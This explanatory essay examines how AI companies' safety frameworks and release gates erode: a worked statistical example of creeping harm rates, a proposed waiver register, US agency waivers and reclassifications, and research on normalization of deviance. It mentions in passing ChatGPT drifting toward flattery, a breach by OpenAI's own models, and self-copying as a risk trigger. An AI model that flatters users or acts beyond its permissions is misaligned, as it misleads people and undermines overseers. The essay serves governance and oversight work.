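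This argument is hard to test because nobody can count the quiet changes that companies decided against. It is also about secret changes, and publicity did not stop Anthropic from giving up its commitment to pause, which it did openly and with reasons while SB 53 was in force. The law may not have covered that change. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic had published a separate, less comprehensive Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. A company that keeps its legal promises in one document and its more ambitious ones in another may be able to weaken the second document without triggering the 30-day rule, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply.

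Disclosure rules are weakest when a company changes how it interprets its framework without changing the text. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was of this kind. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that no independent body can resolve such a disagreement before a release. The article also describes a case at Google, which promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. The gain is a large increase in performance by any ordinary reading, though one reasoning test does not show that a model has become more dangerous.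 SB 53 would not necessarily settle the matter, because it lets each company explain in its own framework when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

The law may also reward vagueness, because a company can break a promise to stop at 20% but not a statement that it "may consider" stopping. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that five leading developers had nonetheless published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

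## How an AI release gate can record waivers and resist erosion

A company can lower its standards without changing a threshold if it judges each release against the one before. Suppose an AI company tests every new model on 1,000 fresh prompts and counts the harmful replies. Its current model gives 20, a rate of 2.0%. A new model passes the launch gate if its rate is no more than 0.5 percentage points above its predecessor's. Each of the next six models is 0.4 points worse than the last, so all six pass, and the rate more than doubles to 4.4%.

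### Six small steps

To judge whether a difference could be luck, statisticians divide it by its standard error, which is the typical size of the random variation in it. They call the result z, and a z above about 2 is hard to put down to chance. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The first release gives 0.004 / 0.00656, or about 0.6. The whole rise from 2.0% to 4.4% gives 0.024 / 0.00785, or about 3.1.

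| Release | Harmful replies in 1,000 | z against the previous release | z against the original | Relative rule | Fixed limit of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | – | – | – | Pass |
| 1 | 24 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 28 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 32 | 0.5 | 1.7 | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 36 | 0.5 | 2.2 | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | 40 | 0.5 | 2.6 | Pass | Fail |
| 6 | 44 | 0.4 | 3.1 | Pass | Fail |

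An engineer who reviews any one of these releases can truthfully report no significant change. If two models were equally harmful, chance alone would produce a z of at least 0.6 in either direction in more than half of such comparisons, and a z of at least 3.1 in about one in 450. Someone who compared each new model with the original would notice the rise at the fourth release. A fixed limit of 2.5% stops the second release, because the company can hold a model back without anyone having to prove that it got worse.

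A model can also pass a fixed limit by luck. If the second model's true rate is 2.8%, it has about a one in three chance of giving 25 or fewer harmful replies and passing. If the third model's true rate is 3.2%, its chance of passing is about 12%, so both would pass only about 4% of the time. The relative rule would also wrongly stop nearly one in five models that had not changed. More prompts would help, but the company would need about 21,000 per model to detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.4% four times out of five.

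Medical researchers call this kind of drift "bio-creep." A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the current one. Everson-Stewart and Emerson explain in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* that after a series of slightly worse treatments, researchers could wrongly declare an ineffective or even harmful treatment effective. How fast this happens depends partly on how good new treatments tend to be and which older treatment researchers compare them with.

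If most AI releases are a little safer than their predecessors, an occasional small step backwards does no lasting damage. But a rule that compares each model with the previous one fails when something keeps pushing models in one direction, as users' ratings may have pushed ChatGPT towards flattery. A company can use that comparison to catch sudden changes and also set a fixed limit to catch slow ones.

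### What a waiver register records

Suppose the second model, at 2.8%, also fixes a flaw that lets attackers read other users' conversations. The company may reasonably want to launch it even though it failed the criterion. It can waive the criterion and record that decision in a waiver register, a permanent list that staff can add to but not edit.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion and version | Harmful replies, version 3: at most 2.5% |
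| Result with uncertainty | 2.8% (28 of 1,000); 95% confidence interval 1.9% to 4.0% |
| Reason | The release fixes a privacy flaw that engineers cannot repair in the old model |
| Approver | The head of safety, by name |
| Compensating measure | A filter that blocked 15 of the 28 harmful replies in tests |
| Expiry | 45 days after launch, or the next release if that comes sooner |
| Earlier waivers of this criterion | One, in March, for a result of 2.6% |

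The approver has to decide whether a rate of 4.0% would be tolerable, because the confidence interval indicates that the true rate could be that high. The compensating measure should be something the company can test, such as the filter, which anyone can rerun on new prompts. A promise to monitor the model closely would be hard to check later.

The last field matters most for resisting erosion. NASA waived the launch constraint on the booster seals for six flights in a row, and senior managers heard of none of those waivers. With a register, the person asking for a seventh would have had to list the other six. The version number similarly shows when the criterion itself has changed, so a reader who finds version 5 in the next entry will know to ask what is different.

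### Rules that give the register force

An expiry date does little unless something happens when it passes. In this company, the criterion becomes blocking again, so the next release must meet it or obtain a new waiver. Fedora's groups renewed their waiver for the Raspberry Pi bug because nothing had changed, which suggests that a renewal should require more than the original. The company could require a more senior approver for the second request, and at the third decide whether to enforce the criterion or openly amend it. It also needs a rule for the model already in use, because otherwise a team could leave the problem in place for a year by postponing the next release.

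A changed metric needs different treatment, because it can hide a failure that a waiver would record. The company should score both the old and the new model under both definitions. Suppose it replaces its prompts with a set that better reflects how people use the product, and the new model scores 1.9% on them. The previous model scored 2.4% on the old prompts, so a chart of the two scores would show an improvement. The full comparison shows the opposite:

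| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| New model | 2.8% | 1.9% |

The new model is worse on both sets. The new prompts draw about a third fewer harmful replies from either model, so a limit as strict as the old 2.5% would be about 1.7%, and the new model would fail it. The company may still decide to keep the limit at 2.5%, but this effectively raises the permitted rate by about half, and the company should record it as a decision rather than as a side effect of better prompts. With only 1,000 prompts in each set, differences this small could easily be noise, so the company would need larger sets to convert the limit properly. The same rule should apply when the company changes the grader.

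The company should also cap the number of open waivers. If the cap is three, a team that wants a fourth must first get one of the waived problems fixed. The cap works like an error budget, but it limits exceptions instead of downtime. Reviewers usually consider waivers one at a time, and each may look small, but if three waived problems each carry an independent 2% chance of serious harm, the combined chance is about 6%. The cap should count waived criteria rather than request forms, or staff will put five failures into one request. Because the cap treats trivial and serious waivers alike, the company might allow no waivers for its most important criteria.

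The person who approves a waiver should not also be responsible for meeting the launch date, which is why the Columbia investigators wanted an independent authority. AI companies have only partly adopted this separation. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's risk reports. But its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra check is useful there because the argument, like OpenAI's clause on careless competitors, uses a baseline that moves with the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

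Finally, staff who object to a launch should get a written reply before it happens. If OpenAI had been required to reply to its uneasy testers in April 2025, someone would have had to write down the company's evidence about flattery, and would have found that the company had no test for it. The company need not agree with an objection, but it should keep the replies so that it can later check how often its testers are right.

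OpenAI has tried something similar with outside reviewers. METR reviewed the company's methods for assessing the risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released publicly. According to METR (2025), OpenAI then published which recommendations it had applied and why. METR had also recommended clear criteria for the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. METR's discussion of OpenAI's response originally mentioned differences between a draft and the published paper, but METR had to remove the reference because OpenAI treats such drafts as confidential. The removal did not change METR's conclusions, but it left out a small part of the history that a register should preserve.

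Any OpenAI employee can nominate a safety incident for publication, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November rules. If people disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The chief executive appoints that group, so it is not the independent route for dissent that a register needs.

### A register in the US government

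The US government already keeps a register with most of these fields, but it covers agencies that use AI, not companies that release it. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use and a written assessment of the likely impact. Agencies had a year to comply or safely stop using any system that didn't.

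Each agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement after explaining in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify every waiver annually and cannot delegate the job. The agency must report a new or revoked waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the evidence, and must also publish a summary or state that it has no waivers. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the government already had a waiver process, but the explicit duty to disclose waivers publicly was new. One weakness is that the same officer must also promote AI use within the agency, and so faces some pressure to proceed.

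By the 3 April 2026 deadline, agencies had hardly used the waivers. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and identified the Energy Department as one of the few using a waiver. The waiver covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department had classed as not high-impact, so the tool may not have needed one.

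Agencies also removed several systems from the scope of the rules in other ways. The Energy Department reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to the stage before deployment. Some of these decisions were probably right. An office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, and OMB asked agencies to retire systems that can't meet the requirements.

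The Department of Homeland Security's changes are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading a system that checks travellers' identities, and deleted the safety information it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot" status, and removed its safety entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" when the department decides a system is lower risk.

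This supports the serious objection that strict gates drive decisions into informal channels. If a waiver requires a written case, a senior signature and a public summary, while reclassifying takes one spreadsheet edit, people will tend to reclassify. NASA did much the same after STS-112, when it assigned an "action" for the foam loss instead of classifying it as an anomaly. The federal evidence does not establish anyone's motive, and agencies may have used few waivers partly because the grounds for granting them were narrow.

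A company can reduce the temptation by treating every way around the gate like a waiver. A decision that a model is only a pilot, or that a criterion does not apply to it, would need an entry with a reason, an approver and an expiry date. OMB had done some of this on paper by also telling agencies to publish a justification whenever they decided that a system it presumed to be high-impact was not. Homeland Security published one for a database of visa applicants, but not for the identity system. A company that adopted the rule would therefore have to reject any downgrade submitted without a reason.

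Another objection is that people will fill in the fields without thinking. NASA kept thousands of waivers and left many of them unreviewed for a decade. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that the federal inventories should not become "a box-checking exercise". Yet even a carelessly completed form can be useful to an outsider. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that the agency had not completed an independent review of the system and was still developing its monitoring. FedScoop could spot the discrepancy because the fields were public.

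To keep the register from becoming a formality, someone outside the product team could pick a few entries at random each quarter and check whether the compensating measures work. The company could also track how many requests approvers refuse. If they refuse none of 40 requests in a year, they may be approving waivers too easily, or staff may be asking only when they have a good case. Reading a few of the entries would help the company tell which.

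### Telling learning from drift

A register can prove that a company relaxed a criterion, but not that it was wrong to do so. A test that might help comes from Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, who argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift as NASA. They compare the Challenger accident with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms:

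| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Boeing modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one, to keep up with Airbus | Companies and countries race one another, and safety work looks like friction |
| False assurance from past success | Each shuttle flight that survived made the next approval easier | A launch without visible harm seems to validate both the model and its tests |
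| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled anomalies informally and did not report them systematically | Safety staff, product teams and leaders work with different information |
| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis that the regulator nominally oversaw | Companies write, run and enforce their own tests |

Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX also resemble the six small steps. Boeing designed the plane's flight control software to act only in rare situations, then expanded the software's authority and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable.

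The paper is less convincing on whether AI companies are already drifting. Its strongest claim is that the burden of proof in AI has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to the reversal at NASA, but three of the four works it cites for this date from 2014 to 2018, before companies had safety frameworks to erode. Barkett and colleagues later acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", since the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies fit their theory but could also reflect organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also accept that three well-documented disasters cannot show how often such drift ends in failure, and that AI companies know far more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did.

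Their test is to look at what each revision follows. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety. If it is drifting, they should follow competitive events, its language should grow more permissive, and clauses about competitors should become entrenched. Barkett and colleagues leave the work of coding the revisions to future researchers. A rough attempt on six changes by three companies gives a mixed result:

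| Revision | Direction | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removes self-copying as a trigger for ASL-3, October 2024 | Looser | A better understanding of the threat |
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval, October 2024 | Looser | A three-day delay and worries about rushed tests |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a competitor is careless, April 2025 | Looser | Competitors |
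| Google DeepMind replaces "2x" the 2020–2024 rate with "historical rates", 2025 | Vaguer | None published |
| Anthropic gives up its general commitment to pause, February 2026 | Looser | Competitors, politics and inconclusive tests |
| OpenAI adds a review before staff can use a new model, November 2026 | Stricter | A breach by its own models |

The changes in the first and last rows look like learning, and the one in the third row follows competitors almost by definition. The change to Anthropic's commitment to pause fits both explanations, because it involves inconclusive tests, which are information about safety, and competitors' behaviour, which is not. Researchers would do better to classify each clause separately than to give a whole revision one label.

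The companies themselves also gave most of the reasons in the table, and a company that wants to loosen a rule for commercial reasons can usually find a safety argument for it. Dates are harder to manipulate, but they can mislead too. If competitors together release a notable model every 14 days, every revision, whatever its cause, will fall within a week of a release. Researchers would have to check whether revisions fall closer to competitors' releases than randomly chosen dates do. With so few revisions, any such pattern would be hard to distinguish from chance.

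A register would provide better evidence if the company had to record its reason for each proposed change before testing the model that would benefit. A proposal in January to loosen a limit, based on a study of how users respond to harmful advice, is more credible than the same proposal made in June after a model has failed.

### Changing a criterion openly

The company needs to be able to amend the gate as well as grant waivers, because otherwise it could not correct the gate's mistakes, including limits that are too lax. An amendment should take effect only from the next release, so that a model that has just failed cannot benefit from it. If the company thinks the old limit was wrong, it can grant the model a waiver on that ground and then debate the limit when no launch depends on the outcome.

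This rule would have changed several of the disputes over AI frameworks. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. OpenAI published its reading of the misalignment requirement on the day it released the model that depended on it. Under the rule, each company would have had to meet the earlier wording or record a waiver. OpenAI could still have argued that its reading was correct, so someone other than the product team would need the authority to interpret the text. One drawback of the rule is that a company that finds an obvious error in a test must still write a waiver, even when nothing is wrong with the model.

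A sensible amendment is easier to tell from a convenient one if the company has stated how much harm it will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year.

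A company with such a limit could revise its capability tests whenever it learned more about how models cause harm, as long as it could argue that the risk stayed within the limit. A competitor's launch would not by itself justify a change. Koessler and colleagues also think that setting the limit in advance can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable.

Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company with a strict risk limit has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. This is sensible, but it leaves a manager free to decide that other considerations outweigh a high risk estimate. The waiver register can at least record the estimate, the limit and the considerations that outweighed the estimate.

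Outsiders could also help set the limits. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want governments, academics and civil society to help choose and oversee thresholds, with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the only judges of whether their products are safe.

An outside body would be much less tempted to raise a limit because a launch was due, but it might be too slow to approve every change to tests that a company revises as often as Anthropic does. It might work for outsiders to set the acceptable risk and for the company's staff to choose the tests, with the old and new versions of any changed test open to inspection.

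### What AI organisations have tried

| Device | Use in AI so far |
|---|---|
| Public record of exceptions | US agencies must publish their waivers; Anthropic published four departures from its policy in 2024 and must now report noteworthy ones |
| Expiry dates that restore the block | US agencies must recertify waivers annually; the blocking rule itself comes from software releases |
| Scoring under old and new definitions | No known public example as a launch rule |
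| Cap on open waivers | No known public example |
| Approval by people who do not run the business | Anthropic requires it when marginal risk is important to the case |
| Written replies to objections | OpenAI replied to outside reviewers of gpt-oss; Barkett and colleagues propose it for internal dissent |
| Outside assessors inside the company | OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 |
| Thresholds chosen with independent bodies | Proposed by Newman and colleagues |

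The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are recent or narrow. Anthropic calls outside review of its risk reports "an experiment" because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. It intends to give reviewers reports with few or no redactions and let them publish their comments, including on whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Embedded assessors could check more reliably than anyone who sees only the published score whether a compensating measure works, or whether a changed test is easier than the old one.

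Barkett and colleagues would go further and let a model advance from one release stage to the next only on affirmative evidence that it is safe. They would separate the authority to halt a model from the authority to ship it, and treat earlier successful launches as precedent rather than proof of safety. OpenAI's proposal for safety documents during training takes a similar approach, but the company was still working on a framework to implement those practices when it published the proposal in September 2026.

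A company can start scoring models under both definitions without waiting for any of this. It only needs to keep its old prompts, its old grader and a working copy of the previous model, and to pay for a few thousand extra replies.
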